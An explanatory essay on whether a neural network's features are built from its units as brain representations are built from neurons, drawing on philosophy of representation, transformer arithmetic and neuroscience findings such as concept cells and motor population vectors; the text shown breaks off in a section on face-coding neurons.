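# Are a neural network's features built from its units as the brain's representations are built from neurons?

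## Units, features and what it means for one to be built from the other

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by sending lists of numbers through a series of layers. Engineers choose the layout, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Much of their work rests on the idea that some internal states stand for things, such as a curve in a picture, the language of a sentence or a particular bridge.

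A unit is a single number in one of the lists of numbers that the network computes. A feature is a pattern across many units, usually one that researchers find with statistical tools after training, though the word has other uses, which cause confusion. A feature clearly involves units, but it is much less clear that it is built from them in the way that a mental image is supposed to be built from the firing of neurons. The answer depends largely on what "built from" means.

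### From an input to a direction

A layer takes in a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and computes the value of each of its units in the same way. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and puts the total through a nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the layer has three units. The first has weights (1, 1) and bias −1, so its total is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. The second has weights (−1, 1) and no bias, so its total is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The third has weights (0, 2) and bias −1, so its total is 1. The layer's activations are therefore (2, 0, 1).

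Those three numbers fix a point in the layer's activation space, which has one axis for each unit. A direction in that space is an arrow from the origin, also specified by three numbers, such as v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which has length 1. We measure how far the activity extends along v by multiplying each activation by the matching number in v and adding the results: (2/3 × 2) − (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 1) = 2. When people call a direction a weighted combination of units, they mean only this kind of sum, with the numbers in v as the weights. Every direction has such weights, so the description fits even directions picked at random. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

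The reading along v does not determine which units produced it, since activations of (3, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 3) would also give 2. Unit activations can also be calculated from readings along directions. The directions w = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and u = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) are at right angles to v and to each other. The original activity reads 2, 1 and 0 along v, w and u, and the first unit's activation is a weighted sum of those readings: (2/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1) − (1/3 × 0) = 2. Units are therefore combinations of directions as much as directions are combinations of units. If units are more basic than directions, the reason must be something other than the arithmetic of weighted sums. One candidate is that the layer applies ReLU to each unit separately and never to v.

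### Three kinds of unit in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. That running vector is the residual stream, and each layer adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the two steps in this way, leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation:

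h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from other token positions. For each position it computes how much weight the other available positions get, and it adds a correspondingly weighted mix of vectors derived from them. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block, and it works on each position alone:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

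W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of biases, and σ is the nonlinear function. σ(W₁h + b₁) is the calculation from the three-unit example, and W₂ turns its results into a vector of the right length to add to the stream. The stream does no processing of its own. Because every step adds to it, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the output of every earlier layer, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out.

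"Unit" can refer to three kinds of number. MLP neurons are the numbers just after σ. MLP output coordinates are the numbers the block passes on after W₂. Residual-stream coordinates are the components of the running sum. It matters which kind a claim is about, because a unit in one place can be a direction in another. When a single MLP neuron is active, the block adds that neuron's activation times one column of W₂ to the stream, and that column generally has a nonzero entry for every residual-stream coordinate.

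There are also far more MLP neurons than residual-stream dimensions. Elhage and colleagues note that a layer typically has four times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. This led them to suspect superposition, in which the stream stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

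They also note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. In theory, then, the stream's coordinates are no better than any other set of axes, although Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that this does not hold in practice. MLP neurons do have special axes in theory, called a privileged basis, because σ acts on each neuron separately.

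### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to neural networks. A vehicle is an internal signal, or some aspect of activity, whose function is to encode something. Its content is the external condition it encodes, which may be an object, property, relation or proposition. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content. Vehicles affect other vehicles and eventually produce the output, and their contents let us understand this causal chain as the performance of a task.

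The word "function" makes this notion demanding. Machine-learning papers often call any intermediate activation pattern a "representation", and by that standard every unit would qualify from the start. Williams and colleagues adopt a stricter reading, which requires someone to show first that the unit or direction encodes information the network can use. The stricter reading is the relevant one when asking whether units carry content.

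Interpretability papers mostly talk of features, and Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, noticed that they use the word for two different things. A 2020 paper on circuits by Olah and colleagues describes features as "connected by weights", which places them inside the model. Yet the same paper mentions neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features, including heads", where the features are parts of a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, imagine an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for one visual feature, such as the colour red, so that a feature is something in the picture. But Williams points out that they also call curve detectors features, and a curve detector is part of the network. He concludes that the word covers both vehicle (the part of the network that represents something) and content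 (what it represents).

This confusion matters when asking what features are built from, because a pattern of activity might consist of MLP neurons but a dog's head does not. It is therefore best to use "feature" for a pattern of activity in the network, usually a direction, that someone claims carries one content. The dog's head is a content, or a property of the input. Readers from neuroscience may be used to the opposite usage. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024), for example, distinguishes "features" from the neural responses related to them.

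Researchers use the word "feature" loosely even when they are referring to something inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and the nodes of circuits (subnetworks that causally contribute to some behaviour) among the things researchers call features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects the concept's presence or expression. The weaker usage has an advantage here because we can call a direction a feature first and then ask whether the claim about its content is true.

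### Four claims

Neuroscientists commonly take the spikes of single neurons as the basic carriers of content. In *Neurosemantics and Categories*, Eliasmith (2005) describes how higher-level carriers are built from these spikes as patterns over whole populations of neurons, such as a pattern in parietal cortex that represents an object's horizontal position. In the comparison with artificial networks, units correspond to neurons and features to population patterns.

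That comparison contains four claims:

1. Units carry content.
2. Nothing smaller than a unit carries content.
3. Features consist of the activity of units.
4. The contents of features derive from the contents of units.

If units carry content and nothing smaller does, then units are basic vehicles, meaning vehicles with no smaller vehicles as parts. A unit's value is a single number, but that number is a total, and a separate term in that total, or a particular band of the unit's range, might carry content of its own.

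The claim that features consist of units is about constitution, the relation between a pattern and the activity that makes it up, whatever that activity means. The arithmetic above nearly guarantees that this claim is true of directions, including those that carry no content. The claim that the contents of features derive from the contents of units is about semantic composition, in which the content of a whole depends on the contents of its parts and the way they combine. Written language has both relations. The word "cat" consists of three letters but does not get its meaning from them, because the letters have no meaning. The sentence "the cat sleeps" consists of words and gets its meaning from theirs.

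A feature could resemble either. Suppose that in the three-unit example the first neuron responds to fur, the second to wheels and the third to whiskers. The direction v has positive weights on fur and whiskers and a negative weight on wheels, so anyone who knew what the neurons respond to could predict that v will read high for cats. Suppose instead that the neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several apparently unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron active for both cats and cars. With the same weights on the same three units, v might still read high only for cats, because the other contributions cancel or never occur together. It would then be hard to say what the neurons' contents contributed to v's content, though someone defending the view that v's content is built from theirs could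 try to treat each neuron as representing a long "either-or" of properties and work from there.

Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of neural representation, which cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors, and liken them to the cells of an organism. They also describe features as linear combinations of neurons. These two statements are compatible if the neurons are not themselves representations. A feature spread over a thousand MLP neurons would then have parts, but none that carry content, so it could be a basic vehicle of representation. Features would consist of units, but the comparison with the brain would still fail.

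Some philosophers already doubt that units carry the relevant sort of content. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) collects several such arguments, including one from Leavitt and Morcos. They recommend understanding networks in terms of distributed representations and complain that research on concepts in networks follows intuition more than testable hypotheses. These arguments concern only whether single units represent human concepts, and a unit might still represent something for which no human language has a word. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that people need not be able to name.

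### What "higher-order" means

Here, a higher-order vehicle is one that has other vehicles as parts. Eliasmith extends his example to a larger population of neurons that represents an object's position in three dimensions. One can divide this representation into representations of horizontal, vertical and depth position, and then divide those into the responses of neurons. Williams and colleagues similarly ask how a network's vehicles for objects and properties combine into vehicles for facts.

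People also call a representation higher-order because it appears in a later layer. The passages Williams quotes from Olah and colleagues put edge and curve detectors in early layers and floppy-ear detectors in later ones. A floppy-ear detector may depend causally on curve detectors, but its activation is a new number computed from theirs and does not contain them. So being in a later layer does not by itself show that a representation has earlier ones as parts. The residual stream is a partial exception, because the outputs of early layers stay in its running sum unless a later layer cancels them. A late state of the stream can therefore contain early contributions, although the activation of a late MLP neuron does not.

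In the philosophy of mind, "higher-order" often has another meaning. It describes a representation of another representation, as when someone thinks about one of their own thoughts. Research on whether language models can introspect, or access their own internal states, concerns representations of this kind. Being higher-order in this sense has no special connection with what a representation is built from, since a pattern over a thousand MLP neurons may represent only the colour red.

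The phrase "higher-order representations" also has looser uses. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Kieval holds that networks can learn useful "higher-order representations" while relying on distributed rather than unit-wise representation. Since Kieval rejects the unit-wise picture, the phrase presumably does not refer to wholes built from units that each carry a content.

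### Which evidence bears on which claim

Recording a single unit while a network processes many inputs shows what the unit's activity correlates with, which is evidence about whether the unit carries content. A probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations, can provide the same kind of evidence for a whole layer. Both kinds of evidence are correlational, and a property may be readable from activity that the rest of the network never uses. This is a serious gap in the evidence that something is a vehicle in the strict sense.

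To get evidence about whether a unit or a feature carries content, researchers change the network's activity, when they can, and see what happens to the output. They may replace a component's activity with zero or with its average, which is called ablation, or add some amount of a direction to the activations.

To find candidate features, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that they train to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few learned directions. Each direction has a weight on each unit, and these weights are the starting point for comparing a feature's content with the contents of its units. A commenter on Williams's post warns that features people find by their local statistical properties need not be the ones they would find by looking at effects on the entire computation.

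We have to rely more on argument to decide whether anything smaller than a unit carries content, and whether features are built from units in a way that units are not built from features, an asymmetry the algebra does not supply. We cannot settle from recordings what counts as part of a vehicle of content. Mathematics helps in places, for instance by showing which changes of axes leave a network's behaviour unchanged.

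The claim that a feature's content derives from the contents of units is the hardest to establish. Establishing it requires an account of what the units represent, a separate account of what the feature represents, and a way to tell whether the feature's content would have been different if the units had represented something else.

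## Arguments about what counts as a vehicle

Any account of what units represent must first ask whether units are the right things to interpret. From the 1980s, connectionists (researchers who modelled thinking with networks of simple units) mostly assumed that they were. Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, held that a unit's value carries content, but that this content is finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task. On his view, those concepts are represented by patterns over many units. A connectionist network uses many of what he called subsymbols where an older kind of model would use one symbol.

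Smolensky's account is close to the comparison with the brain, since its basic units have content and patterns are built out of them. But *On the proper treatment of connectionism* places its level of analysis between models that manipulate symbols and models of the nervous system. Its units are therefore not neurons, and a unit could be basic in Smolensky's sense without corresponding to any single neuron.

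Researchers interpreted a hidden unit (one in a layer between input and output) by collecting the inputs that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. This shared content, called a microfeature, was often a long disjunction that matched no ordinary concept. Researchers then read a pattern across the whole layer as a blend of microfeatures, weighted by how active each unit was. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights usually end up with different microfeatures, and adding or removing one unit changes the content of every pattern in the layer.

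### Clusters instead of units

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, thought that connectionists had gone wrong by not being explicit about which things carry the content. He wanted to work out what a vehicle would have to be like to help explain a network's success, and only then assign contents. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, quotes the four requirements he set. A way of sorting a network's states into types of vehicle should:

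1. capture some property of the mechanism by which the network does its task;
2. leave out the details of individual weights and particular activation patterns;
3. be able to apply to other networks trained on the same task;
4. help to explain why the network gives correct answers to inputs outside its training set.

A complete list of a network's weights would fully describe its mechanism and let us predict every output. But another network can do the same task with quite different weights, so the list would not explain what the two networks have in common. A list of microfeatures has much the same problem.

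Shea proposes that the vehicles are clusters of activation patterns instead. Suppose a hidden layer has two units, and after training one group of inputs produces activations near (0.9, 0.8) and another produces activations near (0.1, 0.2). A new input produces (0.7, 0.9). No training input produced exactly that pattern, but it clearly belongs with the first group. Since nearby points send similar totals to the next layer, the network will probably process the new input much as it processed that group. If networks reliably get new inputs right in this way, the new inputs presumably share some relevant property with the old ones. Shea takes the cluster to represent that property, so neither unit has to represent anything by itself.

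Shea's standard illustration is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in the 1980s to turn English text into a phonetic transcription. In *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, Shea points out that the hidden layer had no relevant clusters before training. After training, its activity fell into two broad regions, one for vowels and one for consonants, although the training procedure scored the network only on individual phonemes. A second network with different weights could have the same two regions, so clusters meet the requirement that vehicles be shareable.

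On this proposal, single units can be vehicles, depending on where the clusters fall. In the output layer of a network like this, each cluster lies along the axis of one unit, and researchers have found hidden layers where this is roughly true. In a network with no nonlinear function, the distinction between clusters and units hardly matters, because someone could transform the weights so that only one hidden unit was ever active at a time, without changing the outputs.

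I have to say "nearby points" is carrying most of the weight here.

 

Shea favours clusters because nearby points have similar effects on the next layer, whatever its weights are. That is true, but once training has fixed the weights, distant points can also have identical effects. For example, a unit in the next layer with weights 1 and −1 receives a total input of 0 from both (0, 0) and (5, 5). The trained weights make differences matter along some directions but not others, so the states that affect the next layer in the same way need not form a cluster.

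Clusters also work better for networks whose inputs each belong to one of a few classes. A language model's residual stream may carry the language, topic, grammar and tone of a passage all at once. Twenty yes-or-no properties that vary independently have 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations, which could require a million clusters but only 20 directions. A more modest version of Shea's proposal handles this better by treating the centre of each cluster as a basic vector, and every other pattern as a combination of those vectors that gets its content from them. These vectors closely resemble the directions that interpretability researchers now call features, and Williams and colleagues list Shea's paper among the philosophical work that in many ways prefigured the debate about linear representation.

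### Tying a vehicle to a content

A cluster or direction that meets all four requirements still needs a content. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence neuroscientists use to identify content into four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In their example, a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them, and the researchers want to know whether a neural response, r, represents an apple's ripeness, s. They use n for other properties, such as colour.

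Three of the dimensions have formulas. H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty about a variable, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given".

Sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Sensitivity, specificity and invariance each run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high when someone could work out the ripeness from the response. Specificity is high when most of the variation in the response reflects ripeness. Invariance is high when the response does not vary with colour among equally ripe apples.

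The same measures apply to a polysemantic MLP neuron. Suppose that a network sees cats, cars, dogs and trees equally often, and that the neuron is on for cats and cars and off for dogs and trees. Let s be whether the input is a cat. Then H(s) is about 0.81 bits, H(r) is 1 bit and I(s; r) is about 0.31 bits. The neuron's sensitivity to cats is 0.38, its specificity is 0.31, and its invariance to the presence of a car is 0, so it looks like a poor representation of cats. But if s is whether the input is a cat or a car, sensitivity and specificity are both 1. Although "cat or car" sounds odd as the neuron's content, these measures give no reason to reject it.

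A direction that combined this neuron with others to cancel the response to cars would score 1 on both measures for cats alone. It would contain no information that the units lacked, since its value is computed from theirs and processing a signal cannot increase the information in it. Pohl and colleagues note that the same limit applies along the brain's perceptual pathways, where later responses become more specific and more invariant but not more sensitive. Someone who prefers directions to units can claim the same kind of advantage for directions.

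The remaining dimension, functionality, is whether later processing uses the response. A response may carry information about ripeness only because activity has spilled over from somewhere else, and then the decision to eat the apple does not depend on it. The best evidence of use comes from intervening on the response. For example, when Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons that respond most to a particular direction of motion, reports of perceived motion shifted towards that direction.

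How later layers use the cat-and-car neuron could also help determine what, if anything, it represents. If they respond to its activity in the same way whether a cat or a car caused it, "cat or car" is a reasonable description of its content. If they use it only in combination with other neurons, so that the car component is cancelled out, the combination is the better candidate for a vehicle and the neuron may have no content of its own.

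All of these conclusions depend on which properties the researchers thought to include. If they test only apples that turn red as they ripen, a response to redness will look like a response to ripeness until someone tests a variety that stays green. Similarly, if every cat in a set of test images is indoors, a network's response to indoor scenes could look like a response to cats.

### Why having parts does not settle meaning

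Fodor, a philosopher who was sceptical of connectionism, asked what distributed representations are supposed to be distributed over. If the answer is neurons, he thought, connectionists are only describing how brains implement representations. If the answer is other representations, they are repeating the old idea that people build complex concepts out of simple ones. Shea replies that representations can instead be distributed over units that carry information and help to explain how the network learns, but do not represent anything.

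Units constitute a feature without semantically composing it. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* holds that composition requires the meaning of a complex symbol to depend on the meanings of its parts, so a feature's content would have to depend on what its units represent.

Shea offers a colour-classification network by Laakso and Cottrell as a test. For each colour patch, Laakso and Cottrell took 12 readings of reflectance at wavelengths between 400 and 700 nanometres. They scaled each reading to a number from 0 to 255 and wrote it as eight binary digits, so that 211 becomes 11010011. Each digit has its own input unit, which makes 96 units in total. The pattern over the eight units for a reading consists only of their activity, so constitution holds. Yet Shea finds it very hard to see what any one of the 96 units could represent, because a single 0 or 1 makes sense only as part of a number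 spread over eight units.

The example is less decisive than it looks. The leading unit is 1 exactly when the reading is at least 128, which is a sensible thing to represent, and the last unit is 1 exactly when the reading is odd. Each of the eight units divides the 256 possible readings in half in a different way, and together their values leave only one reading. Someone determined to find semantic composition here could therefore give every unit a content and work out the pattern's content from them, much as people work out the value of a written number from its digits.

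But those contents follow from the code, not from the fact that the pattern consists of eight units. Laakso and Cottrell could have used a Gray code, another binary scheme, in which neighbouring numbers differ by only one digit. A reading of 211 would then be 10111010, and the last unit would mark whether the reading leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by four. The pattern would still consist of the same eight units and represent 211, but most of the units would stand for something different. It would also matter whether anything in the network responds separately to oddness. If nothing does, "odd" is a label someone has worked out from the content of the whole pattern, so the content of the whole explains the content of the part.

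So constitution alone doesn't imply semantic composition, even if composition turns out to be true in this case. The inference also needs premises about what the units represent and how the network uses them.

The responses of a network's units to every input determine how any direction responds, but this alone does not show that directions inherit their content from units. It would if content were only a pattern of responses to inputs. On that view, though, randomly chosen directions would also inherit content from the units, and the units would equally inherit theirs from any set of directions that spans the space. Such correlations between responses and inputs also exist before training. Shea says all sides agree that correlation alone is not enough for representation, although they disagree about what else it takes.

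On infotel semantics, one of the theories Shea considers, a state represents the condition whose correlation with it explains why training shaped the system as it did. NETtalk's vowel region correlates with many things, including the shapes of certain letters, but the correlation with vowels is the one that helps the network choose the right phoneme. The region gets its content directly from that correlation. The input units represent text and help cause the region's activity, but the region can represent vowels without anyone defining "vowel" in terms of strings of letters. Shea gets the same result from Fodor's own theory of content, on which the correlation with letter shapes does not count because it depends on the correlation with vowels.

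A defender of units as vehicles could reply that training adjusts the weights to and from each hidden unit. If a unit's own correlation with something helped to reduce the network's errors, that unit might also have content under infotel semantics. Shea's argument shows that a feature can have content when its units have none, but not how often this happens.

The structure of a content is also a poor guide to the parts of its vehicle. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, says that classical and connectionist theorists disagree about this. Classicists hold that structured content needs vehicles with matching structure, while connectionists allow that it might not. A feature that represents red squares may therefore have no part that represents red.

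### Which vehicles are basic?

Smolensky holds that units are basic and patterns over them are higher-order vehicles. Bereska and Gavves hold that features are basic. They argue that if neurons were the basic elements of representation, every neuron would be monosemantic, or tied to a single concept, but many neurons in transformers are not.

That argument depends on the assumption that a basic vehicle must have a content people would recognise as a single thing. But Bereska and Gavves themselves warn against holding features to a human standard, since a model may encode patterns that match no human concept. If a feature can represent such a pattern, it is not obvious why a neuron cannot have the content "cat or car".

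Their better argument is about irreducibility. It uses a definition by Engels and colleagues, who call a feature reducible if it separates into independent patterns that occur together, or if it is a mixture of patterns that never occur together. A neuron that responds to cats in some images and cars in others, but never to both at once, is such a mixture. It is not an irreducible feature because its content can be separated into cats and cars, whether or not people have a word for the combination.

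An irreducible feature can span more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions. Neither dimension identifies the day by itself, so a feature made of directions can have parts that do not carry the kind of content the whole feature carries.

Bereska and Gavves also define features as whatever a network would ideally assign to individual neurons if it had enough of them. On this definition, the features of an actual network are the units of a larger, imaginary one. A unit in the imaginary network is a pattern in the real one, so the definition does not support the view that actual units are basic. It also makes features hard to identify independently, since nobody can inspect the larger network.

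Chalmers made a related point about connectionist models in 1992. As Shea reports it, the items the computation works on are finer-grained than the smallest items with content. On this view, units can be basic to the computation without being basic to representation. Because the nonlinear function acts on each MLP neuron separately, it is easy to assume that neurons are also basic to representation.

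In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues against looking for only one kind of vehicle. He or she accepts that directions carry content, but also counts the relations between activations that attention uses. An attention head, one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer, takes vectors derived from two token positions, multiplies their matching numbers and adds up the results. The total depends on both vectors, so it can't be found by measuring the activations at one position along any direction.

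Any two activations stand in countless relations, so Mallory counts a relation as representing something only if some operation exploits it. Attention does this by comparing the vectors for different words. An older recurrent network, which compresses the text so far into a single vector, has no operation that makes this comparison, so the distances between those vectors represent nothing in it. If Mallory is right, some of a transformer's vehicles are relations, which are neither units nor features, and ranking units against features leaves them out.

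Williams and colleagues, pluralists of another sort, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. They compare it to an animal, which biologists can study as cells or as organs without deciding which is real. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That is a sensible way to choose a description, but anyone who describes a network in terms of both units and features can still ask whether the contents of the features depend on the contents of the units.

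### Identifying the same vehicle twice

Some philosophers, including Shea, Egan and Burnston, are more confident that vehicles are real than that their contents are. Mace argues that this confidence depends on being able to re-identify a vehicle, which means finding the same pattern at another time, in another brain or with another instrument. A pattern that can't be found again might be an artefact of one method. But researchers can only re-identify a pattern if they know which of its properties matter. For a group of neurons, what matters might be the cells themselves, their connections or the places they project to. For a neuron's firing, it might be each spike, the timing of a whole train of spikes or the average rate.

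Neuroscientists deal with this by coarse-graining, or discarding variation until two patterns match. They smooth spike trains, average over electrodes, or treat any activity in roughly the same region as the same. Mace adapts Shea's four requirements to describe this practice, but she sees a danger in the requirement to leave out detail, because the discarded detail might be what represented the content, or one label might cover several different vehicles. She concludes that coarse-graining is good scientific practice but does not establish that the resulting vehicles are real.

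In *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace distinguishes vehicle indefinity, which is not knowing where a vehicle's boundaries lie, from vehicle disjunctivism, which is not knowing which of several candidates is the vehicle. A memory, for instance, might reside in molecules, in synapses or in groups of neurons. Defining a group of neurons by the percentage of cells active in a region makes it easier to find again, but doesn't rule out synapses or molecules as the vehicle. Mace thinks these problems give us good reason to be pragmatists about neural vehicles.

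Much of this is less serious in an artificial network. Researchers can record every activation exactly and rerun the same input. A particular MLP neuron in a trained model keeps the same weights from day to day and is in the same place in every copy of the model. Researchers can also change one number while holding everything else at that layer fixed, which Mace says is impossible in the brain.

A neuron's position in one network doesn't identify its counterpart in a separately trained network, so researchers have to match units or features by their responses or effects and decide how similar is similar enough. Testing whether sparse autoencoders find the same latents across training runs also requires such a cutoff. Within one network, researchers have to decide how high a reading must be for a feature to count as present.

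Complete access to a network does not by itself settle which candidate is the vehicle, either. In the three-unit layer with activations (2, 0, 1), adding three times the direction v = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) gives (4, −1, 3). This changes both a feature and three units, so any effect on the output is an effect of both changes. It also creates a pattern the network could not have produced, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. Mace worries that neuroscientists may be creating some of the patterns they study, and researchers who intervene on networks can do the same.

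But in a network, researchers can do what they can't do in the brain and change all three units while leaving the reading along v exactly as it was. Activations of (4, 2, 0) still give a reading of 2, and ReLU could produce all three values. If the behaviour that v is supposed to explain stays the same after changes like this, but shifts when the reading along v changes, then v is a better candidate for the vehicle than the individual units.

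## What neuroscience shows about neurons and populations

Comparing a network's features to the brain's representations assumes that we know how the brain's representations are built. On the usual account, single neurons carry content, and populations of neurons carry further content derived from the content of single neurons. Neuroscientists disagree about both claims. If the account is wrong, a network whose features do not get their content from its units might be more like a brain than one whose features do.

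The account owes a lot to the neuron doctrine. *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* (Edwards, 2016) describes this as the principle that interactions between separate neurons explain how the brain thinks. The doctrine allows explanations in terms of groups of neurons, as long as they can be fully reduced to explanations about individual cells. Barlow (1972) added a claim about content to this claim about causes.

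Barlow was responding to the idea of a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires whenever someone sees their grandmother and at no other time. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* traces the name to Lettvin in the 1960s. According to Edwards, Barlow thought that grandmother was probably not important enough to have her own cell. Perhaps a thousand "cardinal" cells would fire instead, each representing some aspect of her, such as her mouth or nose, and each could also help represent other faces. The cells would combine roughly as words do in a sentence. People borrow almost exactly this picture of basic and higher-order vehicles when they think about artificial networks.

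### Cells that respond to one person

The best evidence that single neurons carry content comes from cells that were more selective than Barlow's. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from neurons in eight patients with epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, so the researchers could record from the hippocampus and nearby areas involved in long-term memory. They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. They identified which pictures had produced a response, and later showed the same patient three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things.

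Of the 993 signals recorded, 343 came from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons whose spikes could not be separated. Activity counted as a response only if it exceeded the signal's average baseline by five standard deviations. 132 signals responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only about 3% of the pictures. Of these signals, 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing more consistently than to any of 99 random groupings of the pictures.

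One hippocampal neuron fired for all seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston on her own and barely or not at all for the other 80 pictures. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. In a third patient, a signal from a group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient thought were both the Opera House. The signal also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", so a visual resemblance between the buildings can't alone explain its responses. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* explains that researchers call these neurons concept cells because they seem to represent the meaning of a stimulus, whatever form it takes.

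Quian Quiroga and colleagues deny that these results show that each person or thing has its own cell, partly because they found pictures that neurons responded to so quickly. If a patient could recognise 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responded to exactly one of them, a random set of 94 pictures would include the right one for fewer than 1 neuron in 100. But 64 of the 343 single neurons, about 19%, responded to at least one picture. The pictures were not random, since the researchers chose some of them after interviewing the patient, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

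Responses to names are even rarer. Only eight of the 132 responsive signals in the 2005 study responded to both a person and that person's name. A more recent study, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, began with 314 signals that each responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of these also responded to the matching name.

Concept cells are good evidence that a neuron's activity can carry information about something as abstract as a person's identity. They are weaker evidence that the neuron represents that person, because Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not stimulate or silence the cells to test whether the rest of the brain used their activity.

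### Populations that add up their neurons

The standard example of a population whose content comes from its neurons is the coding of arm movement. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner (1986) studied the part of a monkey's motor cortex that controls the arm. Each neuron there fires fastest for movements in one "preferred direction" and more slowly the further a movement is from it. This tuning is so broad that one neuron's firing indicates only roughly where the arm is going, although the animal controls its arm precisely. The researchers treated each neuron as an arrow in its preferred direction, whose length depended on how much the neuron's firing had changed, and added up the arrows. The total, called the population vector, pointed in the direction the arm moved.

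*Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction* gives the usual formula for one neuron's firing rate:

f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − θ_PD)

Here θ is the direction of movement, θ_PD is the neuron's preferred direction, b is its average rate and k is how far the rate rises above that average for a movement in the preferred direction. Take four neurons that prefer right, up, left and down, each with b = 20 and k = 10 spikes per second. The arm moves up and to the right, at about 37 degrees above horizontal. The cosine of that angle is 0.8 and its sine is 0.6, so the neurons fire as follows:

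| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Change from average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | +8 | 8 to the right |
| Up | 26 | +6 | 6 upwards |
| Left | 12 | −8 | 8 to the right |
| Down | 14 | −6 | 6 upwards |

The neuron that prefers left contributes 8 to the right because a negative amount of "left" is "right". The total is 16 to the right and 12 up, which points 37 degrees above horizontal.

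Leeches have a very similar arrangement. In *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding*, Tsytsarev, Volnova and colleagues (2025) describe four pressure-sensitive cells in each segment of the leech, with cosine tuning and preferred locations spaced evenly around the body. Researchers could locate a touch from these cells' spike counts to within 3% of the body's circumference. The leech bends away from a touch with an error of about 8%, so the four cells carry more than enough information to explain that accuracy.

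In these examples we can check whether the population's content depends on the contents of its neurons. If the four firing rates stayed the same but the second neuron's preferred direction were down and the fourth's were up, the total would be 16 to the right and 12 downwards. The same activity would stand for a different movement because its parts stood for different things. This is semantic composition, and someone would have to find it in an artificial network to show that the network's features are built from its units in the same way.

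Faces are a more complicated case. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* summarises the code that Chang and Tsao found in monkey neurons that respond to faces:

r = c·f + c₀

*Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties* describes Chang and Tsao's model of a neuron's response to a face, r = c · f + c₀. Here r is the response, and f is a list of 50 numbers describing the face. Of these, 25 describe shape, such as the positions of the eyes and mouth, and 25 describe appearance after differences in shape have been removed. The list c gives the neuron's preferred axis, and c₀ is a constant. The formula has the same form as the total that an artificial unit computes before its nonlinear function, with c as the weights and c₀ as the bias. But f contains researchers' measurements of the picture, not the signals that the neuron receives.

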